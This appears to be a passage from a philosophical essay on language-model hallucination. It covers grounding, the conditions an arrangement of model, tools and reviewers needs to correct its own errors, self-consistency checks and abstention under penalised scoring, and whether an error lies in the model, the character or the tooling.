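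Floridi and his co-authors also argue that language models do not solve the symbol grounding problem but get around it by using text that people have already connected with the world through experience. On this view, a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from ours. That fits the definition of hallucination well, because the reader turns the output into propositions. But it also means that the definition cannot show whether a false statement was the model's own error, since a misremembered title and a title produced from nothing are equally unwarranted.

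### Inherited constraint and live correction

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) grants for the sake of argument that a model's states have content. He asks instead whether a newly discovered mistake can still change what the system writes. He asks this about an "arrangement", his term for a language model together with the prompts, records, tools, checkers and human reviewers active for a particular task.

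Librarians and readers correct references in catalogues and bibliographies. If the effects of those corrections survive in the training text, they constrain what the model writes. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It requires that the text was revised to fit the facts, so training on human writing is not enough. Propaganda is also heavily revised, but to please an audience or a party. Live answerability requires a way for a new discrepancy to affect the output now. If a cataloguer finds a misprint in a title tomorrow, that discovery cannot affect what a model writes if its training is over and it has no search.

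Reynolds uses this to explain why models are prone to invent citations. Text preserves general patterns, such as what dissertation titles sound like, better than particular records, such as exact quotations, identifiers and author lists. Readers need those particulars to check a claim. He therefore expects access to records to especially reduce such errors. Against Hicks and colleagues, he says that fixing invented citations requires this access, not a better attitude.

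A live route does not guarantee that an arrangement can correct itself. Reynolds requires five things for what he calls corrective control, and a coding task shows how they work together. Suppose a model writes a program to find the median of a list, but the program picks the wrong value when the list has an even number of entries. A programmer's test runs it on 1, 2, 3 and 10, and it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The model reads the error message and changes the program to average the two middle numbers.

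- Target access: running the program lets its actual behaviour reach the model.
- Detectability: the test compares 3 with 2.5.
- Independence: the expected value came from the programmer, so it does not repeat the model's mistake.
- Attribution: the message shows which input caused the failure.
- Uptake: the model can rewrite the program in time.

If the model had written the test itself under the same misunderstanding, it would have expected 3, and the faulty program would have passed. If it had read the message and submitted the old program anyway, there would have been no uptake. ChatGPT's one-shot answer about the dissertation did not meet the first requirement, so the other four could not apply. Retrieval can also fail in this way while appearing to work, for example when an index is out of date or the software passes on only half of a record.

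Correction has limited effect even when it works. If a user supplies Kalai's real title, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same and the next user may get the invented one. Training against automatic checks has a similar limit. The checks correct the model only during training, and the finished model keeps the improvement but cannot check anything new.

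These requirements are less demanding than Bickhard's in one way, because they allow a separate tool or a human reviewer to detect the error. They also leave out what Haugeland cared about most, since an arrangement can revise a program without having anything at stake.

### Self-correction with and without outside evidence

A model can also check its answer by answering the question again. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones, so the method would lower an ordinary accuracy score.

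The researchers then told the models how they would score the answers. When they gave no credit for abstaining, they asked each model to choose the better of its two answers. Every model scored higher this way than with a single answer. The models could therefore to some extent tell their better answers from their worse ones, without any new evidence about the question. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that truth makes no difference to what they produce.

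In other runs, the scoring was equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three or nine for a wrong one. A model should then answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% sure, respectively. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A negative score means that fewer than 75% or 90% of the answers they chose to give were right. The scores do not show whether the models' states overestimated how much they knew, which is misrepresentation, or whether the states were accurate and the models did not act on them.

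A consistency check also separates two of the explanations of the invented title. A model with no information about the title will tend to give two different answers and fail the check, while one that firmly links Kalai with the wrong title will give that title twice and pass. Errors that pass the check are therefore more likely to be misrepresentations in the strict sense, though some will be guesses that the model is very likely to produce.

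To catch a model's settled errors, a checker needs to make different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and two possible checkers each get 100 wrong as well. The first comes from the same developer and repeats 80 of the model's errors, so it disagrees with the model on 20 questions the model got wrong and 20 it got right. The second makes its errors independently, so it repeats only about 10 of the model's. It catches about 90 errors but also disagrees with about 90 correct answers. Reynolds therefore proposes measuring both how often a checker repeats a model's errors and how often it interferes with correct answers.

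More reasoning helps when the model already has the information it needs. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Reasoning can't supply information the model lacks, such as a stranger's birthday.

A model needs outside evidence for facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but they point out that a scoring system that rewards guessing still rewards it when the search finds nothing. Reynolds predicts that different kinds of help will improve different kinds of answers. In a medical setting, access to guidelines should improve answers about official recommendations, while a measuring instrument should improve answers about a particular patient. If access to guidelines helped equally with both,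 that would count against his distinctions. So far he has tried out the analysis only on simulated data.

### The model, the character or the arrangement

An actor who plays a doctor makes no mistake when he prescribes the wrong drug on stage. He does make one if a sick passenger on a plane asks him for advice and he answers in character. Like the actor on stage, a model writing lines for a bluffing professor does its job even when the professor's citation is wrong. Within the story, the professor is mistaken about a dissertation, but the model may represent that dissertation correctly.

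One could treat every chatbot answer this way, as the words of a helpful assistant the model is portraying. Ruyant regards chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe. Reynolds replies that the same words can be correct in the game and false about the world, depending on what someone uses them for. The user who asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation wanted the real title, so a wrong title is an error even if we attribute the answer to a character. But attributing it to a character leaves open whether the model has a false state of its own or has only produced what a knowledgeable assistant would be expected to say.

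When a model uses tools, the error may lie in the source, the model, or the software that connects them. Suppose an agent looks up the dissertation in a library catalogue and reports the wrong title. If the catalogue contains a misprint and the model copies it exactly, the model represents the record correctly, and the cataloguer made the mistake. If the record is right but belongs to a different Kalai, and the model takes it for Adam's, it has misrepresented whose record it is. If the software cut the title in half before passing it on, the system as a whole has given a false answer, but perhaps no state in the model is wrong about what it received.

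Reynolds says that the arrangement in such cases has or lacks the capacity to correct an answer, not that the arrangement itself is mistaken. He also says that it need not be a thinking subject. The boundaries he draws around it shift with the task. A user who checks the title before handing in her essay belongs to the arrangement, because she can still change the result. But it would be odd to say that she and the model together believed the wrong title. If she finds the right title in the library and corrects her essay, the arrangement has repaired its error, while any false state in the model is unchanged.
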